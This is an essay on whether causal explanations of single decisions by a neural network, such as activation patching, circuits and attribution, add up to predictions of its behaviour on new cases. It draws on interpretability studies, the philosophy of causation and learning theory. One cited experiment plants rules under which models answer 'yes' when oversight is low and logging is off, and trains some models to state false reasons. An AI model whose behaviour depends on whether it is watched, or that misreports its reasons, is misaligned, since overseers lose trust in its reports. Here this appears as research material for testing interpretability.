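# Whether causal explanations of single decisions add up to predictions of a heuristic-driven model's behaviour

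## What would it mean for explanations of single decisions to add up?

A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so nobody writes down the rules by which it chooses. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, can still often work out what caused one particular choice. A *per-decision causal explanation* states which inputs or internal parts made a model choose as it did in one case. Researchers test it by changing those inputs or parts and seeing whether the choice changes. It is much less clear whether many such explanations would let anyone predict what the model will do in a situation nobody has examined. *Composition* is the step from explanations of separate decisions to correct predictions of new ones.

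Composition is a pressing problem for models that have no stored goal. A *heuristic* is a simple rule inside a model that responds to a pattern and pushes towards certain outputs. A *heuristic-driven model* chooses through many heuristics acting together, with no separate goal and planner. A goal-directed system, by contrast, stores a representation of its goal and searches for an action that achieves it.

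In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search for outputs, plans or strategies that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, so its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it is one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, and most plants, on their account, carry out heuristics that evolution selected. Anyone who knows a searching system's objective can work out what would serve it in new circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues expect the system's behaviour to keep serving the objective there, because the system computes its behaviour directly from that objective. Forecasts of a heuristic-driven model can't rely on such an objective and have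 to be based on the heuristics themselves.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, for example, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of several language models that produce answers to short arithmetic problems. On the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron (a small computing unit of the network) becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. It raises the *logits*, the raw scores from which the model picks its output, of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the same problem. Each slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they make it the highest. Proponents of shard theory, an account of how past reinforcement shapes an agent, use the word *shards* for influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts.

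"Heuristic-driven" is better read as a matter of degree, because a network can contain something like search while a learned preference still determines its choice. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found puzzles where the correct move appears in the middle layers of the chess network Leela Chess Zero, but the network outputs a different one. Its look-ahead works normally on these puzzles, but its late layers shift towards safe play. When the researchers steered the network against that tendency, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way.

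### Finding the cause of one choice

The simplest method is to change the input. A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If a researcher replaces "Colosseum" with "Louvre" and the answer becomes "Paris", then the name of the landmark affected the answer. The experiment does not show where in the network that effect arises.

*Activation patching* addresses this by replacing an activation, a value that a network computes between input and output, with its value from another input and measuring the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with the same two landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites the activations of one part, such as a layer, with the saved ones, and measures how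 the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" change. A shift towards "Paris" means that the chosen part carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every layer shows which layers carry that information.

The result of a patching experiment depends on the pair of prompts. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts share their language and grammar, so the experiment cannot pick up parts of the network that deal only with those. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model keeps track of language, and that comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would locate the part that determines which fact about the landmark the model recalls. A patching result therefore always explains why the model produced one output rather than the one that the other prompt would have produced.

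The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reduces a patching experiment to four ingredients: a clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest; a corrupted input, on which it does not; a set of internal sites to patch; and a numerical measure *m* of the behaviour. When researchers copy clean activations into the corrupted run, they can express the effect as

(*m* in the patched run − *m* in the corrupted run) ÷ (*m* in the clean run − *m* in the corrupted run).

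A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the behaviour. The score can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it pushes the model the other way.

Heimersheim and Nanda favour measuring effects by the difference between the logits of two answers. Contributions from different parts of a language model mostly add up on this scale, whereas converting them to probabilities distorts them. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how close the two answers already were. Recording only whether the choice flipped is worse still, because many parts usually contribute to a choice, and all the credit can go to whichever one happened to push the model over the threshold.

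A component can contribute to a behaviour even when patching it leaves the answer unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, is therefore too quick to treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere in the network. In a toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda, a component C produces the behaviour only if it receives the right signal from both A and B. Copying A alone from the clean run into the corrupted run has no effect, because B is still wrong, even though A is an essential part of the mechanism. Copying A from the corrupted run into the clean one does break the behaviour, which reveals A's role. If C instead needs only one of the two signals, the results reverse. Corrupting A in the clean run then has no effect, because B suffices, while restoring A in the corrupted run brings the behaviour back.

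Patching from clean to corrupted therefore tests whether a part is *sufficient* to restore a behaviour, and patching from corrupted to clean tests whether it is *necessary* to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. Real models also contain either-or arrangements, in which a backup component sometimes takes over when a researcher disables the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 0.7 of the lost contribution. This makes the original component look less important than it is, though the remaining 0.3 is usually large enough to notice.

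Researchers often gather the parts they find into a *circuit*, a small subset of the network's parts and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on some task or prompt. Whether circuits found for separate prompts share parts has to be tested. Researchers then measure the circuit's *faithfulness*, or how closely it matches what the model computes. Nikankin and colleagues report that the arithmetic circuit in one model has an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations. That figure applies to the kind of prompt on which they measured it. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching supports no claims about a model's behaviour outside the set of prompts used.

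### A catalogue, a list of features, or a rule

Suppose a researcher has correctly explained fifty choices made by one model. The researcher might now have any of three different things, which are easily confused.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to give yes-or-no answers according to planted rules. The experiment is a good case because the right answer is known. Each input describes a situation through ten named fields, and each rule depends on one to four of them. In one scenario, a model might answer "yes" when the level of oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk exceeds 70, whatever the other seven fields contain.

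To begin with, fifty explanations of this model's answers are a *catalogue of past causes*. In one case, the model answered "yes" because logging was off, and would have answered "no" with logging on. In another, it answered "no" because the risk was only 40. The catalogue may contain nothing about the fifty-first case even if every explanation in it is accurate.

The researcher may notice that oversight, logging and risk come up repeatedly in the catalogue, while the other fields never do. These three form a *list of recurring decision features*, where a decision feature is a property of the situation, or its representation inside the model, that causally affects choices. The list helps the researcher decide where to look, but it doesn't determine the model's answer when oversight is low, logging is on and the risk is 90.

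For that one needs a *rule that predicts new choices*, and only this is composition. Zhong and colleagues note how much more information the rule takes. A decision tree that tests *d* fields on every path has 2^*d* − 1 branching points, each of which can have its own threshold. With four fields there are four names to find but fifteen branching points to get right. They accordingly score the two achievements separately, with one measure for naming the correct fields and another for predicting answers. (They do not claim that the models store their rules as trees. The tree is a device for knowing which fields matter.)

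Standard works on explainable machine learning disagree on whether explanations of single decisions can lead to a model's general rule. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), an explanation of why a bank's model rejected one loan does not lead to a global understanding of the system. The survey *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes a route from single instances to groups of instances, then to modules, and finally to the whole model. These claims cannot both be right in general, and the answer seems likely to vary with the model and the form of the explanations.

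Whether explanations of single decisions add up depends a good deal on their form. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts from hundreds of explanations, each a simple model that approximates an opaque one around a single case, and picks out a small set that can stand in for the whole set. On many problems, as few as five are enough. But each of these explanations already gives an output for any input, whereas a statement like "The model answered yes because logging was off" does not. The procedure also assigns each known case to the simple model with the smallest error on it, which requires knowing the opaque model's output. For a new case, that output is what we are trying to predict, so something else must determine which simple model applies.

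### What a predictive account needs

An account that predicts the choices of a heuristic-driven model has to supply four things:

1. the decision features to which its heuristics respond;
2. the *activation condition* of each heuristic, meaning the contexts in which it has any influence;
3. the *combination rule*, meaning how the influences of several active heuristics jointly settle the choice;
4. some way to tell that a new case falls outside the account.

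Explanations of single choices give more direct evidence about the features than about the combination rule. Suppose one heuristic pushes towards accepting an offer with strength 2, and another pushes towards refusing it with strength 3. When both are active, the model refuses if their influences add, but accepts if the first heuristic blocks the second. A researcher who has only examined cases where one heuristic was active would have the same correct explanations either way, and no basis for predicting what the model does when both are active.

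An account built from explanations of single decisions also needs a way to recognise cases it does not cover. Seppäläinen and colleagues partly measure this with *coverage*, the proportion of cases for which at least one explanation in the set predicts the model's output to within a chosen tolerance. They suggest that a new case could count as an outlier if no explanation fits it. This is useful, but it identifies the failure only once the model's output is available for comparison, and a warning in advance would be more useful. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of warning to the engineering tolerances of a well-understood instrument, which specify the edge cases where it may fail.

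### Testing a prediction

The test of whether explanations of single decisions add up is how well they predict choices that weren't used to build them, compared with a simple baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends a similar test with human readers, which involves showing people explanations of a model's mechanisms, asking them to predict its behaviour on inputs held out for the test, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who saw no explanation.

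Raw accuracy means very little without a baseline. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used three distances in a maze to predict whether a network would reach a piece of cheese. On mazes not used for fitting, their predictions were right 82.4% of the time. Always guessing the most common outcome, that the network reaches the cheese, was right 71.4% of the time. Predictions from the three distances were therefore 11 percentage points more accurate than the constant guess, with somewhat more than a third fewer errors.

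Always guessing the most common choice is the least demanding baseline. Sometimes a fairer one is what could be predicted from the same observations without any explanation. Zhong and colleagues used this second baseline in their experiment. Their predictor, a pair of language models, was given ten of a model's answers, with or without the output of a tool for inspecting the model's internals, and had to predict further answers. When the researchers had trained a model to describe its own rule truthfully, prompting it for its reasons worked at least as well as any of the internal tools. When its stated reasons were missing or false, tools that estimate how strongly each input field moves the answer added 3 to 5 percentage points, while several other popular tools gave no reliable benefit. A comparison with a constant guess would have credited the tools with whatever the ten answers already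 revealed.

Where the new cases come from also matters. *In-distribution* inputs resemble those a model was trained on, or those a researcher used to build an explanation; *out-of-distribution* inputs differ from them systematically. A prompt may resemble the model's training data yet be unlike any prompt used to build the explanation.

Hubinger and colleagues give an example of why the distinction matters. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" both describe its behaviour there perfectly, so a predictor built on either would pass any test that used similar mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two descriptions lead to different predictions, and at most one is correct. *Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI must study how models train, therefore calls for controlled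 changes of distribution that keep the supposed mechanism intact but disable the competing shortcuts. A researcher who believes that the agent seeks doors should repaint them and predict its path before running it.

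## Why might explaining choices one by one never yield a general account?

A sceptic about composition can grant that every explanation in a researcher's catalogue is true. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A causal explanation of a single choice identifies what made the difference in that case, compared with the alternatives the researcher tried.
2. However many choices the researcher has explained, at least two rules fit all the explanations and disagree about some case nobody has examined.
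3. The explanations themselves give no reason to prefer one of those rules to another.
4. Therefore, explanations of single choices never yield a general account of how the model chooses.

### Two models with the same explanations

Suppose two models choose left or right depending on whether a lamp is lit and whether a bell is ringing. Researchers have examined three of the four possible situations.

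| Lamp | Bell | OR model | Exclusive-OR model | Examined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | silent | right | right | yes |
| lit | silent | left | left | yes |
| off | ringing | left | left | yes |
| lit | ringing | left | right | no |

One model goes left when a lamp is lit, a bell is ringing, or both (OR). Another goes left when exactly one of these features is present (exclusive OR). When only the lamp is lit, both models go left, and when a researcher switches it off, both go right. The explanation "it went left because the lamp was lit" is therefore true of both models. The same test with the bell shows that "it went left because the bell was ringing" is also true of both. The researcher has found the right features but has no basis for predicting what either model does when the lamp is lit and the bell is ringing.

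These explanations are incomplete. In the lamp-only case, the researcher could also have rung the bell. The exclusive-OR model would then have switched to right, so its choice depended on the bell's silence as well as on the lamp. But ringing the bell amounts to examining the fourth situation, and with more features, even changing every feature one at a time isn't enough. With a fan as a third feature, for example, one model might go left when exactly one feature is present, and another when an odd number are. If the researcher explains the three cases with one feature present by changing each feature in turn, every change switches both models from left to right. But when all three features are present, the first model goes right and the second goes left.

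With *n* yes/no features there are 2^*n* situations and 2^(2^*n*) possible rules. After a researcher examines *k* situations, 2^(2^*n* − *k*) rules still fit. Ten features give 1,024 situations. If the researcher explains fifty choices and tests each by changing all ten features one at a time, the choices and tests together cover at most 550 situations. At least 474 remain, so at least 2^474 rules fit everything the researcher has seen. For models of this kind, the second premise follows from arithmetic and holds until the researcher has examined every situation.

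The third premise is weaker, because researchers usually know or assume something besides the explanations. Suppose each feature, when present, adds a fixed amount to a score, and the model goes left when the score is above zero. The score must be negative when neither feature is present, and positive with either one alone. Each feature must therefore add a positive amount, so the two together give a higher score than either does alone, and the model goes left. Under this assumption the three examined cases settle the fourth, and exclusive OR is impossible. The researcher still needs some evidence that the influences add, since the explanations don't supply it. (Theories of reason-based choice rely on a different assumption of this sort, that one fixed weighing of features lies behind many choices.)

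### From one event to a general claim

Philosophers have long disputed how causal claims about single events relate to general ones. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes *token causation*, which relates particular events ("the drought caused the famine"), from *type causation*, which relates kinds of event ("drowsy driving causes crashes"). An explanation of one decision is a token claim about a model, but forecasting the model's behaviour requires something closer to a type claim.

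A causal claim about a single event (a token claim) can be true without a matching general claim (a type claim) being true. In an example the entry takes from Michael Scriven, someone reaches for a cigarette, knocks over an ink bottle and stains the carpet. Reaching for the cigarette caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes doesn't generally cause stains. In another example, due to Deborah Rosen, a golfer hits a ball into a tree and it rebounds into the hole, though hitting trees doesn't generally get the ball into the hole.

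Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Some hold that type claims are generalisations about token claims, others that a token claim is true partly because a type claim is. Ellery Eells held that neither is more fundamental and that very little, if anything, about one follows from the other. His view would best support the sceptic who doubts that explaining choices one by one can yield a general account.

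*The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall* (Hitchcock, 1995) takes a well-known example from I. J. Good that supports Eells's view. Moriarty is about to push a boulder off a cliff, with a 90% chance of killing Sherlock Holmes below. Watson gets there first and pushes it in a random direction, which cuts the chance to 10%, but the boulder kills Holmes anyway. Watson's push caused the death even though pushes of that sort prevent deaths, so the causal relation in a single case seems to be the opposite of the general one.

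Hitchcock argues that the conflict comes from changing the comparison. Watson's push made Holmes's death more likely than if nobody had pushed the boulder, but less likely than if Moriarty had pushed it. The same is true of such pushes in general. On this account, token and type claims describe the same kind of probability relation, and each needs a stated alternative. Patching experiments need one too, as the pairs of prompts about the Colosseum showed. A researcher who finds that a feature caused one choice but seems to prevent such choices in general should first check that both findings use the same comparison.

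Hitchcock's reply removes the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't let anyone infer the type claim from one case. On the probabilistic theory he works with, "C causes E" means that C raises the probability of E across a sufficient range of background contexts. A single explained choice is evidence about only one context. Philosophers disagree about how many contexts are sufficient. Eells requires C to raise the probability in all of them, while Brian Skyrms and Elliott Sober require C to raise it in at least one and lower it in none.

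In both models in the table, the lit lamp produces left when the bell is silent. When the bell is ringing, the lamp makes no difference to the OR model but switches the exclusive-OR model from left to right. On Skyrms and Sober's criterion, "a lit lamp causes left" is therefore true of the OR model and false of the exclusive-OR model, even though the same token claims hold for both in every examined case.

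Type causal claims can also be true without any instances. Hitchcock observes that eating a kilogram of uranium-235 causes death, though nobody has died that way and probably nobody will. People know this from physiology and the physics of chain reactions. If something similar is possible for neural networks, forecasts about unexamined situations will have to rest partly on knowledge of how the network works, which a longer list of past choices can't replace.

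### Features that change sides

The same feature might also make a choice more likely in one context and less likely in another. The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends *holism about reasons*, the view that a consideration which favours an act in one situation may count for nothing in another, or count against it. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) gives two examples that holists use. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it, but allegedly not if you had stolen it. The pleasure an act would give someone normally counts in its favour, but allegedly counts against it when the act is torturing a cat for fun.

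The lamp in the exclusive-OR model behaves like this. It favours left when the bell is silent and right when the bell is ringing.

An *enabler*, as holists use the term, is a circumstance that lets a feature count as a reason. According to *Reason Holism, Individuation, and Embeddedness* (2018), Dancy does not treat the enabler as part of the reason, because the feature can be present without the enabler. The bell's silence is an enabler for the lamp. In a heuristic-driven model, the counterpart of an enabler is an activation condition. An explanation can correctly name the feature a heuristic responds to but omit this condition.

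This creates a problem for arguments from matched pairs. *The Significance of Value Additivity* describes a famous pair from James Rachels, in which one man drowns his cousin and another finds his cousin already drowning and does nothing to help. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels infers that the difference between killing and letting die can't matter in euthanasia either. Shelly Kagan objects that people who argue this way covertly assume that value is additive, so that a factor which makes no difference in one pair makes none anywhere. A researcher makes a similar assumption when they patch a component on one pair of prompts, find no effect, and rule the component out for other prompts.

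Holism alone doesn't show that explaining choices one by one could never yield a general account. In Berker's formulation, it requires only that each feature reverses or loses its force in *some* possible context. The feature could still push choices in the same direction in almost every situation a model will meet.

Dancy and other *particularists*, who deny that finitely many exceptionless principles capture morality, do add a stronger thesis. Berker calls it *non-combinatorialism*, the view that no finite formula gives the overall verdict from the reasons present and their weights. He argues that accepting both theses leaves the notion of a reason without content. He compares this to a version of Newtonian mechanics in which the force between two particles depends on every other particle present, and no formula gives the total force from the individual ones. It would then be unclear what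 "the force that this particle exerts on that one" meant, since it would be neither the acceleration the particle would cause on its own nor a fixed contribution to the total.

Berker's objection also applies to claims about heuristics. Saying that a model contains a heuristic pushing towards left is a very weak claim if the heuristic's direction and how it combines with others can vary without limit. There must be some regularity in when the heuristic is active or in what it contributes.

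For neural networks, non-combinatorialism is also false as it stands, because a trained network's architecture and weights are a finite formula that gives its output for every input. But that formula may be far too long for anyone to use, and a short rule may be hard to find from examples. In *Particularists' Reasons for Action*, Lechler discusses a formula in which the weights of two reasons add up, except that the total falls by 500 whenever the first has a weight of exactly 10. A researcher who had explained choices where the first reason had a weight of 9 or 11 would reasonably expect plain addition at 10, and would predict a total that was 500 too high.

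### Interpretable parts and interpretable wholes

Studying the model's parts and then combining the findings may not avoid these problems. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that connecting interpretable pieces in an understood way does not necessarily produce an interpretable system. He uses his own knowledge as an example. He knows how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor and memory, how to write machine code for that processor and a compiler for a language such as Python, and how to program and train a neural network in Python. He therefore understands all the low-level pieces from which a neural network is built and how they connect, but he doesn't really understand what goes on inside a trained network.

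He criticizes the idea of hiring, say, ten thousand researchers to interpret one small circuit each. He thinks the more pieces there are, the more of the difficulty lies in working out the whole from the parts.

One commenter replied that nobody on the other side disputes this. They believe only that people can *choose* to build interpretable wholes out of interpretable pieces, and some very complicated systems are already interpretable. Another commenter doubted that the existing interpretations are good enough to give solid guarantees. A third pointed out that the transistor example also supports the other side, because engineers who understand transistors can treat them as simple units and work out how they form memory and processors. This seems right. Understanding the parts sometimes isn't enough to explain the whole, as in Wentworth's example, but for the processor it is. Engineers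 designed the processor so that its parts would interact in a few known ways. Nobody designed the trained network that way, so whether its parts combine as neatly is an empirical question.

Wentworth is discussing *understanding*, and prediction is easier in one respect. Anyone who knew every transistor and wire could simulate the machine and compute what the trained network would do on any given input. But this is just running the model one input at a time, and it doesn't show in advance how the model would behave across a whole class of situations.

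A small extension of the lamp and bell shows what evidence from internals can add. Code each feature as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and give both models an internal unit *h*, which is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Both models go left when their score is above ½, but they compute it differently:

- OR model: score = lamp + bell − *h*
- Exclusive-OR model: score = lamp + bell − 2*h*

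In the three examined situations *h* is always 0, so copying its value from one of these runs into another changes nothing, and patching makes *h* look irrelevant in both models. A researcher who reads the weights will see that *h* counts once in one model and twice in the other. Patching can also distinguish the models if the researcher copies the bell's activation from the bell-only run into the lamp-only run, which creates a combination inside the model that none of the examined inputs contained. Internal evidence can therefore distinguish models that the original explanations could not, provided that it covers parts that were inactive in the explained cases.

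### What an agent's behaviour leaves open

A formal version of the sceptic's second premise exists for agents. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive what an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one. Their main assumptions about the agent are these:

- It behaves as if guided by a *world model*, a set of causal mechanisms linking decisions, circumstances and outcomes.
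- It takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- It is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects in the familiar environment.

The observer has data on the agent's decisions, their circumstances and the resulting utility, but doesn't know the world model.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Whether a patient does well depends on the treatment, on blood pressure (level 0 or 1), and on unobserved traits that divide patients into five equally common types. In the training population, two of the types have blood pressure at level 1 and three at level 0. Treatment 1 works for three of the five types and treatment 0 for two, so the AI prefers treatment 1.

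Now suppose the AI has to treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the training data perfectly. In the first, treatment 1 would now work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so an AI with this model would choose treatment 1. In the second, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so the AI would choose treatment 0. The models disagree only about the three types of patient whose blood pressure was never at level 1 in training, which are unobserved combinations like the fourth row of the table.

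The paper also proves when an observer *can* rule a decision out. In this simple setting, with the new situation fixing blood pressure at level 1, treatment 0 is ruled out exactly when

P₁(level 1 and success) + P₀(level 1 and failure) > 1,

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities in the familiar environment under treatments 1 and 0. In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. But suppose that 90% of training patients had been at level 1, where treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The sum would be 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35, and the observer could be certain that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Prediction is possible when the new situation is close enough to what was common in training. Data from several environments helps as well. At the other extreme, if the AI learns only that the cause of patients' blood pressure has changed,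 and nothing about how, its past behaviour rules out no decision at all.

Heuristic-driven models may not satisfy these assumptions. Bellot and colleagues require only that a world model can represent the agent's behaviour, not that the agent contains one. They also extend their results to agents that maximise utility approximately, or that pursue a proxy for the utility the observer measures. But if the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to that utility, the agent's behaviour again places no limit on what it will prefer. A medical AI made of heuristics could also choose treatment 0 whenever a patient's notes mention a second drug, regardless of what it would predict about the patient's health. The results that let an observer rule decisions out therefore don't apply to such a model without further argument.

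The negative results carry over more easily, because dropping an assumption about the agent can only add candidates that fit the data. If two candidates already disagreed about a new case, they still do. But an observer who replaces the assumption with a different one may rule out some candidates. For example, knowing that a model adds up the influences of a few heuristics could exclude many candidates that assuming utility maximisation would allow, as it excluded exclusive OR above.

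The paper also does not show that evidence from a model's internals is subject to the same limits, since its theorems are about behavioural data. Bellot and colleagues attribute the observer's uncertainty to not knowing the mechanisms that produce the agent's decisions, and in one example they show that partial knowledge of the causal structure gives strictly tighter bounds. This is a reason to look inside models, but it leaves open whether patching a limited set of prompts reveals enough of the structure to help. A separate impossibility theorem concerns feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output.

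### "No guarantee" and "never"

If a researcher has explained only finitely many choices, and nothing excludes any rule in advance, the explanations don't help predict the choice in an untested situation. If the only options are left and right, exactly half of the rules that fit the explained choices give left there and half give right.

Explaining choices one by one can sometimes yield a general account, because researchers can sometimes justify excluding some of the possible rules. Suppose there is good evidence that a model's answers depend on at most four of ten yes/no features. At most about 13.8 million rules have this form. A given rule that is wrong in more than 10% of cases has at most a 0.9^200 chance of fitting 200 cases drawn at random, which is less than one in a billion. The chance that even one of the 13.8 million rules is that inaccurate and still fits all 200 cases is therefore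 below 1%. A researcher who finds a rule of this form that fits all 200 can be more than 99% confident that it will correctly predict at least 90% of further cases from the same source.

Explanations of single choices could reduce the number of cases needed. If they had correctly identified the four features, only 65,536 rules would remain, and 150 cases would give the same assurance. But the assurance covers only new cases drawn in the same way as the old ones. If cases drawn that way never combine a lit lamp with a ringing bell, a rule can pass the test and still be wrong whenever both occur.

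## When would recurring decision features predict new choices?

Defenders of composition think that most of the rules that fit a researcher's explanations can be excluded if the same few decision features drive many of the model's choices and their influences combine in the same way each time. If both claims hold, a situation nobody has examined is a new combination of known parts. Similarly, a shopper who knows every price in a supermarket can work out the cost of a basket nobody has filled before by adding the prices. A discount for buying two particular items together would make that total wrong, but the shopper would only have to learn about the discount, not the price of every possible basket.

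### Choosing by properties

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, develop a theory of this kind for human choices. Classical choice theory explains a person's choices by how they rank the options. If Ann ranks apples above bananas and bananas above coconuts, that ranking doesn't predict whether she would choose a mango. In Dietrich and List's theory, people rank bundles of properties instead, so the ranking may apply to a new option if its properties are familiar.

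In their theory a context offers some options, and it can also include surroundings such as background music. A property may depend on the option alone (being big), on the context alone (chocolate is on offer), or on both (being the last fruit of its kind). The theory then attributes two things to the person:

- a *motivational salience function* M, which gives for each context K the set M(K) of properties the person cares about there;
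- a *fundamental preference relation*, which ranks bundles of properties and stays the same in every context.

The person sees each option as the set of properties in M(K) that the option has, and chooses an option whose set ranks highest. Dietrich and List call M and this ranking together a *reasons structure*.

Context can affect choices in two ways. With *context-variance*, the context changes which properties the person cares about. In one example, a character called Coco ignores the size of a fruit unless the smell of chocolate makes him hungry. With *context-relatedness*, some of the properties the person cares about involve the context. Another character, Pauline, always cares about the same properties, but one of them is politeness, which to her means not taking the last fruit of its kind, so whether an apple is a polite choice depends on what else is in the basket.

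In a heuristic-driven model, the salience function would correspond to the activation conditions, and the preference relation to the combination rule. The theory doesn't require a stored goal. It also covers people who go down a checklist, using each criterion only to break ties left by the previous one. But it assumes that the ranking of bundles never changes, which is a substantial assumption about a trained network.

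### Predicting a choice nobody has seen

A third character, William, is as polite as Pauline and otherwise takes the largest fruit. When a basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, the smell makes him forget his manners and take the largest. An observer has seen him choose three times, once with music playing.

| Basket | Music? | William takes |
|---|---|---|
| two small apples, one big banana | no | a small apple |
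| the same, plus one small chocolate-covered pear | no | the big banana |
| two small apples, one big banana | yes | a small apple |

The observer concludes that William puts politeness before size, that chocolate switches off his politeness, and that music makes no difference. To predict what he will take from the second basket if music is playing, Dietrich and List's *courageous* predictor first finds the context properties that changed his motivation in the observed cases, here only chocolate. It then treats the new context like an observed one that matches it in those properties, and so predicts the big banana.

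This prediction assumes that music also has no effect when chocolate is present. If music instead restores William's manners, he will take an apple. Similarly, the OR and exclusive-OR models differed only when both features were present. Dietrich and List prove that the courageous predictor is accurate if a reasons structure that extends the observed one explains all the person's choices, and if no further context properties affect what motivates the person in the new contexts.

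Safer predictions need weaker assumptions but cover fewer cases. The *cautious* predictor applies only where the available bundles of properties exactly match those in an observed context. If the observer doesn't consider the kind of fruit relevant, this includes a choice between two small oranges and a big mango without music. The prediction is that William will choose an orange, even if he has never seen an orange or a mango. This prediction is correct if some reasons structure explains his choices in all contexts. A *semi-courageous* predictor falls between the two. It ignores properties that don't motivate the person but requires the context properties to match those of an observed case.

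The three choices also fit a different William, who likes small fruit best but prefers big fruit when chocolate is on offer. Offered one small apple and two big bananas, the polite William takes a banana and the other William takes the apple. Dietrich and List accept that several reasons structures can fit the same choices but predict different later choices. They suggest choosing between these structures by favouring simpler ones and using evidence other than choices, such as verbal reports or neurophysiological data. For a neural network, the obvious counterpart is evidence from its internals, which researchers can intervene on far more freely than on a person's brain.

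The observer also has to limit which properties may count. If properties can be as specific as "being this banana in this basket", they can explain every possible pattern of choices. The explanation is then just a list of past choices and can't predict new ones.

### What regularity buys

A regular combination rule is valuable because it has far fewer parameters than an unrestricted one. Suppose a model computes a score from ten yes/no features and chooses according to that score. If the features' effects add, the rule has one baseline and one weight per feature, for 11 parameters. Letting every pair of features interact as well adds 45 more, for a total of 56. An unrestricted rule can have a different score for each of the 1,024 combinations of features.

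| Combination rule | Parameters with 10 features | Parameters with 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 11 | 101 |
| Additive plus all pairs | 56 | 5,051 |
| Unrestricted | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

If a researcher knows that each of the ten features adds a fixed amount to the score, they can measure the score with no feature present and with each one alone, then calculate it for the other 1,013 combinations from those 11 cases. If the features also interact in pairs, measuring the 45 pairs as well is enough to calculate every score. *Tight $L_\infty$ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (Van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without measurement noise, a deterministic procedure that is accurate on every case needs exactly as many measured cases as there are parameters. The researcher must be able to read the score itself, for example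 as a difference between two logits, and not just the resulting choice.

Real combination rules are unlikely to be purely additive, so much of the positive case depends on interactions being *sparse*, meaning that only a few of the possible ones matter. The researcher doesn't know in advance which ones matter, but picking out one subset of *n* features takes only *n* yes/no answers, so identifying *s* relevant subsets should take about *s* × *n* answers. Van Doornmalen and colleagues show that the number of noiseless cases needed does grow roughly this way, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 features and 20 relevant subsets, that is on the order of 2,000 cases.

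This saving disappears when interactions are dense. If every subset of features can have its own effect, the score in one situation doesn't constrain the score in another, so the researcher has to examine all 2^*n* situations.

In these results, a rule is "sparse" if it has few terms, where each term depends on whether an odd or even number of the features in some subset is present. Exclusive OR counts as very sparse by this definition. A rule can therefore be learnable from few cases even if people would not find it natural.

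For sparse rules with no more terms than features, van Doornmalen and colleagues find that noise raises the amount of data needed from about *s* × *n* to about *s*² × *n*, another factor of 20 in the example. They require accuracy in every situation. Accuracy on average takes much less data but can be badly misleading. In one of their examples, the true score is the average of *n* features, each coded as 1 or −1. With 400 features, nearly all situations have scores close to zero. An estimate that gets the sign of every non-zero score wrong has a typical error of only 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but someone who used it to find the situation with the highest score would pick the one with the lowest.

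How researchers obtain their cases also matters. For yes/no rules with *k* terms, *The List-Decoding Size of Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions* (2015) proves that on the order of *n* × *k* × log *k* random cases are enough to identify the rule in principle, though finding it can still take an impractical amount of computation. According to *Sparse Polynomial Learning and Graph Sketching* (2014), almost all the algorithms then known for learning rules with few terms had to choose their own test inputs. This favours the defenders of composition, because researchers who build causal explanations by intervening can do the same.

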